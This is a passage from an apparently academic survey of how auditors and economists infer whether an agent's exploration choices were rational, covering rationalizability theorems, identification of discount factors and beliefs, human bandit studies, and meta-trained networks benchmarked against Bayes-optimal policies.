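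For more than half of the firms to choose X, their signal has to be less accurate. Suppose the firms always get a signal for X when X is better, and get the same signal with probability α when Y is better. With an even prior, waiting is worth 5γ − αγ, which must be at least 4, so α can be at most 5 − 4/γ. The share that waits and chooses X is (1 + α)/2, so it is at most 3 − 2/γ. A deviation rule shows that no other story allows a larger share. Under this rule, every firm that is about to wait instead bets at once, on X with probability (1 + γ)/2 and on Y otherwise.

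The auditor can also use the formula to infer a minimum discount factor from the firms' choices. If a share s of firms wait and then bet on X, the discount factor γ must be at least 2/(3 − s), as well as at least 4/5. A share of 80 percent requires γ to be at least 0.91. Firms whose news nearly always leads them to X could have bet on X at the start, so by waiting they give up payoff for information that rarely changes their choice, which only a patient firm would do. This gives a lower bound on patience, whereas studies of human choice often aim for a point estimate.

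These bounds also limit what someone can get others to do by controlling their information. De Oliveira and Lamba simplify a model by Jeffrey Ely and Martin Szydlowski in which a manager wants an employee to work for two periods. Finishing the task adds 3 to the employee's payoff, and each period of work subtracts 2. An easy task takes one period and a hard one takes two. An employee who works both periods therefore loses 1 whether the task is easy or hard, while one who stops after finishing an easy task gains 1. Even if the manager decides what employees learn and how often tasks are hard, at most half of employees will work both periods, because otherwise they would do better on average by never starting.

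### When the population bounds fail

Unlike Theorem 1, the population theorems assume that the firms have the same payoffs and that their signals are independent of one another. If every firm reads the same two industry reports, the first favorable and the second not, all of them may invest and then pull back. The auditor can then test only whether each observed sequence is rationalizable by itself. The theorems still hold if different firms have different sources of information, because averages of rationalizable distributions are also rationalizable.

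The firms must also be right about how often each signal arrives. The executive in the first example expected good news seven times out of eight. If the second report is in fact always bad, every executive with those beliefs will pull back, and will be acting sensibly on them. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, argues that without assuming a correct prior, Bayesian rationality puts essentially no testable restrictions on how an agent's beliefs change. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that may misunderstand their signals, provided that the set of states is finite and the prior covers all of them.

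An auditor of exploration can't assume the agent's beliefs were correct, because the dispute is usually about whether they were reasonable. Theorem 1 still holds when the agent's beliefs are mistaken, since the designer's story requires only that the agent held the beliefs it describes.

### Information that depends on the agent's actions

In de Oliveira and Lamba's model, signals arrive whatever the agent does, so every action leaves the agent equally well informed and the value of information doesn't affect its choice. Given two slot machines, such an agent would pull the unknown one only if it expected a payoff of at least F. An auditor who used this model would therefore mistake a pull made to gain information for evidence that the agent expected at least F.

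In *Information design in multistage games*, Makris and Renou (2023) extend Theorem 1 to signals that may depend on the agent's past actions. Their 2021 draft, *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, shows why this matters with an example. An agent presses one of three buttons in each of two periods. The left button never pays. The center button pays 1 in one state, and the right button pays 1 in the other. The agent presses left, then center.

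If information arrives regardless of what the agent presses, this sequence is dominated. Replacing the first press with a coin toss between center and right would gain one half on average in each state without lowering later payoffs. But suppose that pressing left reveals the state and that the agent learns nothing otherwise. Starting from even odds, an agent that presses left first earns 0 and then a certain 1. Guessing twice also earns 1 on average, so pressing left is optimal, but only tied with guessing. In a three-period version, pressing left first would be strictly better, earning 2 compared with an average of 1.5 from guessing.

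Makris and Renou therefore use a stricter condition, "sure dominance". An alternative plan must improve on the sequence even if the agent loses its source of useful information by deviating from the recommended course. The plan must also leave an agent who would have followed any other sequence at least as well off. To reject left-then-center, the auditor would need a plan that earns more than 1 in the state where center pays and at least 1 in the other state, to avoid harming an agent who was going to press left and then right. An uninformed agent can't do both, because the payoffs of any single press in the two states add up to at most 1, so those of two presses add up to at most 2. Makris and Renou prove that a sequence is rationalizable exactly when it is not surely dominated. Every surely dominated sequence is also truly dominated, but this example shows that the converse is false.

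The defense of the left button works only if the agent doesn't see its payoffs until the end. If it could see whether center paid, pressing center would reveal the state just as well and earn one half on average. In a bandit problem, the agent sees each reward. Makris and Renou's general framework allows for this because the auditor can specify signals that the agent is known to receive. The designer may add further information but may not take those signals away.

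The bounds in de Oliveira and Lamba's two main examples hold even if the agent's actions affect what it learns. The executive's problem ends if the executive doesn't invest, and the firm's ends if it bets immediately. The deviations behind the bounds of 4/5, 2/3 and 3 − 2/γ all stop the game at once, so they earn the same whether or not the agent would have learned more by continuing. As of March 2025, however, de Oliveira and Lamba describe extending their population theorems to action-dependent information in general as an open question.

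Even with the extension, an agent that never explores usually passes, as it did in the ten-round game. De Oliveira and Lamba show that any sequence that is not apparently dominated is optimal under some prior for an agent that receives no news, and always playing safe is not apparently dominated if the risky machine might pay less. We can therefore use known payoffs alone to show that an agent gave up reward for no possible benefit, but not that it should have tried something that might have been worse.

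### Several agents with the same evidence

Outside a designed experiment, an auditor may not know the payoffs either. Deb and Renou (2021) do not assume that payoffs are known, and derive predictions by comparing agents who learn from the same evidence. There are two states, and each agent repeatedly chooses between x, which is better in one state, and y, which is better in the other. The agents share a prior and see the same signals, so they always agree on the probability that x is better. They may differ in how high this probability must be before they choose x.

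The auditor sees only the choices. Deb and Renou prove that the choices are rationalizable exactly when no two agents choose differently in one period and have swapped choices in another. A swap can't be rationalized because the first agent's move from x to y requires the shared probability to have fallen, while the second agent's move from y to x requires it to have risen.

Deb and Renou illustrate the test with two employers who read the same job applications. The first invites a certain man to interview but not a certain woman, and the second invites the woman but not the man. Common beliefs and one fixed threshold per employer cannot explain these decisions. If the decisions about men and those about women pass the test separately, the employers may be applying different thresholds to men and women, which Deb and Renou treat as suggestive evidence of discrimination.

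The test depends on agents sharing information. If each agent may have private signals of any kind, every set of choices is rationalizable. Deb and Renou also consider private signals that always favor the same state for everyone but differ in strength. With such signals, the test excludes only swaps between consecutive periods if the state never changes, and nothing if the state can change. They require each choice to be strictly better than the alternative, because otherwise a designer could justify any choices by claiming that every agent was always indifferent.

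An auditor could use the same comparison on two agents that see each other's results from a risky arm that is either good or bad. If one agent leaves the arm just as the other starts using it, the behavior of at least one of them needs another explanation. This test works only if each agent's threshold stays fixed. The threshold is fixed in an endless game with a constant discount factor, but in the ten-round game the threshold for a first trial rises as the rounds run out. Two agents that plan over different horizons could therefore swap arms without either making a mistake.

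## Human choices: estimating beliefs and patience together

The firms that waited before betting on a technology gave the auditor a lower bound on their patience, whatever information they had. Economists who study recorded choices usually want more than a bound. To predict how people would respond to a new tax or price, they try to estimate what people value, what they believe and how steeply they discount. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields with this aim, dynamic discrete choice in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in computer science. Researchers in both fields assume that people maximize expected discounted reward and work backward from their choices.

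### Ten observed numbers and two hundred unknowns

In these models, a person in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. The action is worth

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from the new state, and the expectation uses the person's own beliefs about where the action leads.

People in the same recorded state often choose differently. Economists explain this by adding a random amount to the value of each action, which the person sees and the economist doesn't. If these amounts follow a distribution called the extreme value distribution, the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a is proportional to e raised to the power Q(s, a). For any two actions, it follows that

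ln( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Choice frequencies therefore reveal only differences between action values. If someone plays a risky machine 60 percent of the time and a safe one 40 percent, the risky machine is worth about 0.41 more to that person, in units set by the size of the random amounts. The person may enjoy the risky machine 0.41 more now and expect the same from both in the future, or may enjoy it 1 less now and expect 1.41 more from it in the future.

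Suppose there are ten states and two actions. An economist with unlimited data learns ten numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. By Rawat and Rust's count, the unknowns are one discount factor, 10 rewards and 200 beliefs about which state follows each state and action, or 211 in all. (The probabilities of the next state must add up to one, so 20 of the beliefs are redundant. But the count also takes one action's reward in each state as known, which the economist would have to justify.)

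For any set of choice probabilities, there is a reward function that fits them perfectly. Rawat and Rust set the reward of each action to ln π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it in state s. Suppose every state has a value of zero. Each action's value Q then equals its reward, and the choice formula gives back the observed probabilities. A state's value is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over its actions. Here that sum is the total of the probabilities, which is one, so the state's value is zero, as supposed. The discount factor and the beliefs only multiply these zero values, so the fit is perfect whatever they are.

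Knowing people's beliefs isn't enough to identify their discount factor from their choices. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace the standard results to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Even if the economist knows the true probability of every transition and assumes that people know it too, for every discount factor from 0 up to 1, some set of rewards fits the choices. Fixing one action's reward in each state makes that set unique for each discount factor, but every discount factor still fits, so no record of states and choices could refute such a model.

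The economist must also make an assumption about the distribution of the random amounts. Abbring and Daljord report that if the economist leaves it almost unrestricted, every discount factor fits again, even when the rewards have a known form.

### Assuming correct beliefs or known rewards

Economists most often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs equal the true frequencies. They can then estimate the 200 transition probabilities from records of which states followed which. That leaves 11 unknowns for ten numbers. Abbring and Daljord say researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, which leaves ten unknowns.

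This calculation still relies on knowing one action's reward in each state. Sometimes there is good reason to assume a value for that reward. For example, in a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the economists assume that a reader who stops reading gets zero reward from then on. But if the assumed rewards are wrong, the model will still fit the recorded choices perfectly and may mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

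Assuming rational expectations is a bigger problem when auditing exploration than when studying car purchases, because there the dispute is about the agent's beliefs. If a person avoids a good machine out of unfounded pessimism, an economist who assumes correct beliefs will conclude that the person dislikes the machine.

One can instead assume that the reward is known and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson, Rust and others, in which the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The economists infer from the direction of the serves how the players believe each direction affects their chance of winning. They argue that the players' mistakes come from distorted beliefs. Had the economists assumed rational expectations, they would have had to explain the same serves differently, perhaps as a preference for one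 side of the court.

Knowing the rewards removes only a few unknowns. In the ten-state example, 200 beliefs would remain unknown, so the tennis study also restricts the form beliefs can take. Also, few activities have a reward as clear as winning a game. Even in a slot-machine experiment, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, a bored player may switch machines just for variety.

### Changing the future but not the present

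To estimate a discount factor, economists look for something that changes a choice's future consequences without changing its current reward. Abbring and Daljord use the term "exclusion restriction" for the assumption that the current reward stays the same. In one of their examples, a Medicare drug plan in the United States, patients paid 25 percent of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead cuts back earlier if the threshold is close, even though the next prescription costs the same as before.

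If a purchase has the same current reward in two states, then any difference in how often people make it must come from the future:

difference in log odds = γ × difference in expected future value

Several discount factors may solve the equation because the expected future value also depends on γ, though applied economists have often assumed that only one does. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states in which a person chooses an action 50 percent of the time in one state and 49 percent in another, so the log odds differ by 0.04. The future values differ by about 0.12 with a discount factor of 0.34, and by about 0.04 with a discount factor of 0.95. In both cases, the discount factor times the difference in future values is about 0.04, so the person could be very impatient or very patient.

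Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition, only finitely many discount factors fit once the economist rules out values arbitrarily close to 1. For decisions about when to stop an activity for good, they show that only one fits. Allowing for present bias, an extra preference for the present over all later periods, adds a second discount parameter. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), finding both parameters requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

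Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. Suppose a purchase has the same current reward in two states and leads to the same future from both. If people buy more often in one state, no discount factor can explain the difference.

For someone playing slot machines, the number of pulls left is a natural candidate for this kind of restriction, because it affects how useful the information from a pull is but not what the pull pays. However, Abbring and Daljord assume rational expectations throughout. Without that assumption, either impatience or a firm prior could again explain why a player explores no more with fifty pulls left than with two.

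### Several environments, several horizons

Another approach is to watch people with the same rewards in different environments. To see why this helps, imagine adding a bonus h(s) to each state, which the person receives on arrival, discounted by one step, and pays back on leaving. The reward of an action changes by

γ · E[ h(s′) | s, a ] − h(s)

Each bonus is canceled by its repayment, so the person behaves as before. An economist who observes the person in only one environment therefore can't tell the original rewards from the altered ones. But the expected bonus for each action depends on where that action leads, so if the actions start to lead elsewhere, the original and altered rewards predict different behavior.

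*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a result of this kind for two agents with the same rewards but sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors. Either no reward function fits both agents, or exactly one does, apart from an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for this uniqueness. With ten states, for example, each agent has ten unknown state values, and the equations linking the two agents must determine all but one of these twenty. The last always stays free because adding a constant to every reward changes no choices.

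These theorems assume that the discount factors are known. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, try to recover them together with the rewards. They have in mind groups such as intensive-care doctors who share a goal but differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. Each additional expert adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor, so with enough experts the equations should rule out most combinations of discount factors.

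Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated tasks, trying discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, only the true discount factors fit. With two experts in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors they tried was compatible with some reward function, and about 40 percent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. Rawat and Rust summarize the paper as showing that experts with different horizons identify both rewards and discount factors. This overstates the evidence, which comes from a numerical search in these tasks, not a general theorem.

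This approach assumes that rewards are the same across people or environments. If one doctor cares more than another about avoiding a second intubation, the method may treat a difference in values as a difference in patience.

### When the person is still learning

Rational expectations is a reasonable approximation for a commuter who has driven the same roads for years, but not for someone facing an unfamiliar slot machine. Suppose that a safe machine pays 0.52 coins per pull and an untried one actually pays 0.30 on average. A player who tries the second machine is exploring. If we assume that the player already knows the true rate, the trial teaches them nothing and loses 0.22 coins on average. We would then have to attribute the choice to enjoyment worth at least that much, or to a random term in the choice formula.

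Estimators that don't model beliefs explicitly have the same weakness. They use the recorded transitions directly, and Rawat and Rust point out that this amounts to assuming rational expectations.

Rawat and Rust note that the state in a model of a learner must include the learner's current belief. The economist can't observe this belief, but can compute it from the prior and the results the learner has seen. Rational expectations then means assuming that the prior matches the distribution from which the machines were drawn. Outside a laboratory there may be no such distribution, but in a laboratory the experimenter can choose one and then ask whether each learner's prior matches it.

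### A separate prior for each player

Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, did this with 451 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 games with four arms and 15 pulls per game. The researchers drew each arm's payoff rate from a Beta(2,2) distribution once for the whole study, so everyone played the same games, though in different orders. The screen showed each arm's past wins and losses.

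Their model of optimal play assumes that the player plans over all remaining pulls, doesn't discount, and starts every game with the same Beta(a,b) prior for each arm. Only a and b can differ between players. For each prior, the researchers worked backward from the last pull to find the best choice in every position.

One of their examples shows how much this leaves open. After eight pulls of a ten-pull game, the four arms have these records:

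| Arm | Wins | Losses | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | If the player expects many good arms |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Under priors in between |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | If the player expects mostly poor arms |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Never |

For each of the first three arms, some Beta prior justifies choosing it. No Beta prior justifies choosing the fourth, because the first arm has the same prior and, being untried, no losses. Beta priors can therefore justify most choices in this position, but not all.

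Players sometimes make mistakes, so the model includes an accuracy parameter, the probability that the player makes the optimal choice on a given pull. Without this parameter, a single choice of the fourth arm would rule out every prior.

Steyvers and colleagues compared optimal play with three simpler rules:

| Model | Rule | Players it described best |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Pick any arm at random | Very few |
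| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeat an arm after a win, switch at random after a loss | About half |
| Success ratio | Pick the arm with the highest (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2) | About a quarter |
| Optimal play | Plan ahead from the fitted prior | About a quarter |

The last two rules and win-stay lose-shift each have their own accuracy parameter. To compare the models, the researchers averaged the probability of each player's choices over a grid of 289 priors and all levels of accuracy, rather than using only the best-fitting prior for each player. A model that can fit many patterns of play gives each one less probability on average, so this method penalizes the optimal model for the freedom to choose a prior.

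They also tested whether the method could tell the models apart by simulating 451 players following each rule. It identified the right rule for 98 percent of the guessers and all of the others. This was an easy test, since the simulated players always followed their rule exactly and the optimal ones all had the true Beta(2,2) prior. For the real players, the proportions barely changed when the researchers tried eight other assumptions about accuracy.

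The fitted priors varied widely among the players whom optimal play described best. Some players seemed to expect mostly good arms and others mostly poor ones. Most priors were weaker than the true one, which is equivalent to four pseudo-observations, but a few were much stronger.

These estimates depend on the inputs the researchers fixed, so a player who plans only a few pulls ahead may look pessimistic in the model. Steyvers and colleagues also acknowledge that players may learn over 20 games what the arms are usually like, while their model gives each player one unchanging prior. Another study of human bandit play, *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, relaxes both assumptions. In its best model, the learner gradually forgets old results and plans only partly ahead. This model predicts trial-to-trial choices better than several earlier models, including optimal Bayesian ones.

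### Just-so stories

Some psychologists object to this whole way of explaining behavior. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian just-so stories in cognitive psychology and neuroscience*, argue that researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in many arbitrary ways until the model fits, which makes the model unfalsifiable. A just-so story is an explanation made up to suit a known outcome. Bowers and Davis say that such analyses can explain "almost any behavior as optimal", and that psychologists should look to biology, evolution and the way the brain processes information to constrain their theories.

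A story of this kind is easy to invent for the half of the Amsterdam players who followed win-stay lose-shift. Suppose they were certain that a machine that has just paid is the best bet for the next pull. Suppose they also believed that after a loss, the other three machines are equally good bets, better than the one that failed but not as good as one that has just paid. Under that prior, win-stay lose-shift is Bayes-optimal. Steyvers and colleagues could not have reached this conclusion, because their priors assume that each machine has a fixed payoff rate. A researcher willing to change the priors after seeing the data could have concluded that these players were optimal too.

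In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that Bowers and Davis misdescribe why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and that they do not evaluate the Bayesian framework against specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis respond that it is not always clear what a Bayesian model explains beyond the claim that people perform nearly optimally.

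The bandit study meets the demand to test optimal play against specific alternatives, and a simpler rule described the choices of about three quarters of the players better. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore doesn't apply to that comparison, though it would if the researchers had been free to add priors until every player's choices counted as optimal.

The charge is stronger against the individual priors. A person may not hold the fitted beliefs even if optimal play describes their choices better than three simple rules do. The study has a little evidence from outside the fit. People with higher general intelligence scores had fitted priors with means closer to the true mean of one half, but the correlation between score and distance was only −0.18, and Steyvers and colleagues treat such results as exploratory. A stricter test would be to estimate each person's prior from ten games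 and use it to predict their choices in the other ten. If the fitted prior only describes choices in the first ten games, it should predict the rest poorly.

### Payoffs seen one at a time

So far the difficulty has been that an observer can't work out a person's beliefs. But there is also one kind of belief that people can't check against their own experience, however much they explore. In *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, Gui and Taşkesen (2025) consider an agent who chooses one arm per round and sees only that arm's payoff. Payoffs may be related across arms within a round, but the rounds are independent. They prove that the agent can learn from this data how each arm's payoffs vary, but never how the payoffs of different arms in the same round are related.

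Suppose each of two arms pays one coin in half of the rounds. They might always pay together, never pay together, or pay independently. Because the player sees only one arm per round, any given record of play has the same probability in all three cases. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the player's beliefs about the relation unchanged, however often they pull each arm. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, survived because the agent never made the one move that would have tested it.

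In ordinary play, not knowing how the arms' payoffs are related does no harm, because the expected reward of any policy depends only on how each arm pays by itself. But suppose the player can see both payoffs before each choice. If the arms always pay together, this information is worth nothing. If they are independent, it raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, and if exactly one arm pays in every round, the expected payoff rises to 1. Gui and Taşkesen show how to compute the lowest and highest possible expected values of the better payoff in each round, given what the agent can learn about each arm. Here those values are 0.5 and 1.

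A theory of behavior can still rule out some behavior if it makes the right assumptions. Gui and Taşkesen model players in games who are optimistic about the joint distribution of the random parts of their payoffs. If the players may hold any beliefs about these random parts, the model can fit any behavior. If their beliefs must match the distribution for each option separately, which they can learn from experience, the model rules out some behavior.

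An auditor could apply the same restriction to a player who refuses to pay 0.1 coins for each look. Refusing is optimal if the player believes that the arms always pay together, and even a perfect record of single pulls is no evidence against that belief. Testing it requires showing the player both payoffs in the same round, and one round in which only one arm pays would refute it.

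## Networks trained on a known distribution of tasks

Steyvers and colleagues had to infer the Amsterdam players' priors from their choices, because nobody had a record of the experiences that shaped those priors. A neural network trained from scratch has no experience before training. If its designer drew the training tasks from a known distribution, an auditor can take that distribution as the prior and compare the network with the Bayes-optimal policy under it. This is like assuming rational expectations, except that the designer chose the task frequencies and can publish them before the network plays.

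### Why training favors the Bayes-optimal policy

The training method is called memory-based meta-learning. At the start of each episode, a program draws a task at random, such as a pair of slot machines with new payoff rates. The network doesn't see the rates. It plays for a fixed number of steps, keeping a memory of its actions and their results, and then the program clears the memory and draws another task. Only the network's weights, the numbers that the training algorithm adjusts to raise the average reward, carry over from one episode to the next.

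Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this should produce Bayes-optimal behavior. If p(θ) is the probability of drawing task θ, the average reward of policy π over many episodes approaches

J(π) = Σ_θ p(θ) · E[ total discounted reward | θ, π ]

A Bayesian agent with prior p maximizes the same quantity. The network also has to act on its history alone, so it can't distinguish tasks that have produced the same results so far. Its best action after a given history is the one that does best on average across the tasks that could have produced that history. Those tasks appear in the training data in proportion to p(θ) times the probability that θ would produce the history, which is Bayes' rule before normalization, so nobody has to program the rule into the network.

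In the earlier slot machine example, with two pulls and no discounting, each pull is a choice between an untried machine and a safe payment of 0.52 coins. If the training program draws the machine's payoff rate uniformly between 0 and 1, the average rate among episodes in which the first risky pull wins is 2/3, so networks that stay with the machine after a win earn more than those that switch. Trying the machine, then staying after a win or switching to the safe payment after a loss, earns 1.093 coins on average. Playing safe twice earns 1.04, so training favors trying the machine. If the program instead draws rates from a Beta(10,10) distribution, the same plan earns only 1.022 coins, and training favors playing safe.

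A designer who trained the network on uniform rates can no longer excuse its refusal to explore by claiming a Beta(10,10) prior. They could still choose training tasks that make exploration pointless, for example by including many machines that stop paying after any departure from a chosen policy. But the auditor could find those machines in the task generator and object to them before seeing how the network behaves.

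### The first detailed comparison

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks. In ten, the network predicted the next observation in a random sequence. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-loss payoffs and two with normally distributed ones. In the simplest bandit, the program drew both arms' payoff rates uniformly at the start of each episode. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and training on the bandits ran for 100 million steps with a discount factor of 0.95.

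The researchers chose tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could calculate. For the bandits they used Gittins indices, which are optimal only in an endless game. At a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after step 20 carry 36 percent of the total weight in an endless game. On the twentieth and last pull, the agent can't use anything it learns, but the index still includes a bonus for learning. A perfectly trained network could therefore do slightly better than this benchmark. For win-or-loss payoffs, an auditor can compute the exact optimum by working backward from the last pull, since two arms and 20 pulls allow only 10,626 combinations of wins and losses.

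For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues compared the probabilities that the network and the Bayes-optimal agent assigned to each next observation. For the bandits, they measured behavioral distance as the absolute difference between the two agents' average total rewards over 500 episodes. They couldn't compare action probabilities because several policies may be equally good. For instance, either arm is optimal on the first pull of two identical arms. To reduce noise, they scored each pull by the arm's true expected payoff, which the network never observes.

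In all 14 tasks, Mikulik and colleagues found the trained networks virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. They trained ten networks for each task, each from different random starting weights. The networks behaved differently from one another early in training but converged on the Bayes-optimal behavior. They also performed well in episodes of 30 steps, ten more than in training.

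A small difference in reward is weaker evidence than matching choices. A network that explores a little too much may lose reward early in the episode and gain it back later, which the undiscounted total doesn't show. An auditor can detect this by also comparing discounted totals and checking the sign of the difference.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks keep track of evidence as a Bayesian would. In a two-armed bandit with win-or-loss payoffs, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm, while the network's memory holds 512. They gave the network and the Bayes-optimal agent the same histories, reduced the network's memory to its four main directions of variation, and trained a translator from each agent's states to the other's. They checked how close the translated states were to the real ones, and whether an agent placed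 in a translated state would still act well.

Translating from the network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse often produced different behavior, probably because the network retains more information than it needs. A Bayesian predictor of coin tosses is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in two different states because training doesn't reward it for merging them.

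In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often translated into Bayesian states about as well as those of trained networks, because a large random network tends to give every history its own state. Finding the correct counts of wins and losses in a network's memory therefore doesn't show that the network uses them to choose its actions.

### A gap that the designer can't explain away

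*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks. Standard networks again came close to the Bayes-optimal reward in ordinary two-armed bandits, and also in bandits whose reward rates change over time. They fell short in two harder tasks that require an agent to give up reward to gain information.

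One of these is the "oracle bandit", which lasts six pulls and has eleven arms. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, pays a tenth of the best arm's number, so a payment of 0.3 means the third arm is best. On average, the oracle pays only 0.55, while a randomly chosen ordinary arm pays 1.4.

From these payoffs and the discount factor of 0.95, we can calculate what different policies should earn:

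| Policy | Expected discounted reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the oracle, then the arm it indicates | 22.04 | 0 |
| Try ordinary arms in turn until one pays 5 | 12.40 | 9.64 |
| Pull the same ordinary arm every time | 7.42 | 14.62 |
| Pull the oracle, then the same ordinary arm regardless | 6.57 | 15.47 |

The first policy is Bayes-optimal. An agent that never explores loses about two thirds of the available reward. Its designer can't explain the loss by proposing a different prior, because the training program fixed the probabilities. Before training, the parties could agree on the largest shortfall they will accept.

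The last row shows why the auditor should look at the agent's choices as well as its shortfall. An agent that explores by consulting the oracle but ignores the answer earns less than one that never explores. According to Kuo and colleagues, the standard network learned to pull the oracle first but didn't use the information consistently. Its shortfall came from failing to exploit that information, so more exploration wouldn't have helped.

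The researchers also trained a second kind of network on the same tasks. One part learned to predict the next observation and reward, and another part learned to choose actions from the resulting summary of the history. This network learned the Bayes-optimal policy for the oracle bandit. Since both networks trained on the same distribution, a difference in priors can't explain why only one succeeded.

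Oracles are hard to learn from reward alone, plausibly because a network that can't yet use the oracle's answer earns 0.85 less on average by consulting it than by pulling an ordinary arm. But the network can learn to use the answer only from episodes in which it has consulted the oracle. It can thus end up exploring too little even though training rewards the right policy.

### When training doesn't reach the optimum

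The theory describes the policy that maximizes average reward, but training may not find it. Ortega and colleagues call reaching the optimum a very strong assumption. Mikulik and colleagues say their conclusion holds if the network can represent an optimal policy and training converges to it, but that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks. Performance dropped sharply when they replaced the network's memory with a short window of recent steps.

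The objective may also include terms other than reward. Mikulik's group and Kuo's both added a term for the randomness of the network's choices. The policy that maximizes the combined objective need not be exactly Bayes-optimal for reward.

Despite these problems, an auditor can still use the training distribution to measure a network's shortfall, whatever caused it. But the auditor can't infer the network's beliefs from that distribution alone, because an imperfectly trained network may act as if it had a different prior, or none.

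Outside small problems, the benchmark is usually an approximation too. De Vries, He and colleagues (2026) note in *VariBASed* that even tracking a Bayesian agent's beliefs is typically intractable. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VariBAD, an approximate method in which the agent maintains an explicit estimate of which task it is in and uses the uncertainty in that estimate to choose actions. If such an approximation falls short of the optimum, an auditor who uses it as the benchmark will underestimate the network's shortfall.

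An auditor can prove that a network underperforms without knowing the exact optimum. If another policy earns more on the same distribution, the network falls short of the optimum by at least the difference. In the oracle bandit, comparison with the simple rule "pull the oracle, then the arm it indicates" shows that an agent earning 7.42 falls at least 14.62 short. Failing to find a better policy, however, doesn't show that the network is close to optimal.

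### Which training distribution?

Even when the designer has a complete record of the training tasks, "the training distribution" can mean either the finite list of tasks the network saw or the wider distribution from which the designer drew them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that networks trained on prediction and classification tasks can behave like a "memorizing" Bayesian predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, or a "generalizing" one, whose prior is the wider distribution.

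The choice of prior can determine whether the network is right to refuse the untried slot machine. Suppose a designer draws four payoff rates from the uniform distribution, gets 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and trains the network on only these four machines. Four draws all fall below 0.52 about 7 percent of the time. If the prior is the list of four, no risky machine is worth trying and the network is right to refuse, but if the prior is uniform, refusing is a mistake. A designer who can choose between these priors after the fact regains some of the freedom that the training distribution was supposed to remove.

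Training on many different tasks reduces the problem, because a large sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four Bayesian predictors on training sequences. As the number of distinct tasks grows, a generalizing predictor overtakes a simple memorizing one. Longer sequences have a similar effect. These results concern prediction, so they don't show where the switch would happen for a network that has to explore.

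For many networks, nobody can write down either distribution. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trains language models on bandits with specified payoff distributions, but the models start with whatever they had already learned from text. An auditor can still use the bandit distribution as a standard of performance if the designer accepts that it describes the job, but can no longer infer from it what prior the model started with.

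### Trained for one pull, exploring for many

The training distribution determines the benchmark's prior but not its discount factor or horizon. A network's behavior may not match the discount factor and horizon used in training, although those are the obvious values to use in the benchmark.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a network on three-armed bandits whose payoff rates stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an agent that knows the best arm gets 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 between episodes, the network scored 0.704, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling. Its score fell to 0.043 when the payoff rates stayed the same for only one episode on average, and to −0.052 when they cut its memory to 32 tokens (the units in which the network reads its history).

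They then set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so that training rewarded only the immediate payoff. Information about the arms has no value to an agent with that goal. Yet the network still tried different arms at first and switched less later, with no appreciable loss in performance. In a grid where the agent has to find a goal, the same change lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above random play.

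Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network imitates Thompson sampling. Its payoff estimates vary with incidental details of its history, and this variation may act like random draws from a posterior. They acknowledge that they haven't established this mechanism theoretically. The high score in the bandit is weak evidence of deliberate exploration, because a purely greedy Bayesian may also switch arms after a few losses.

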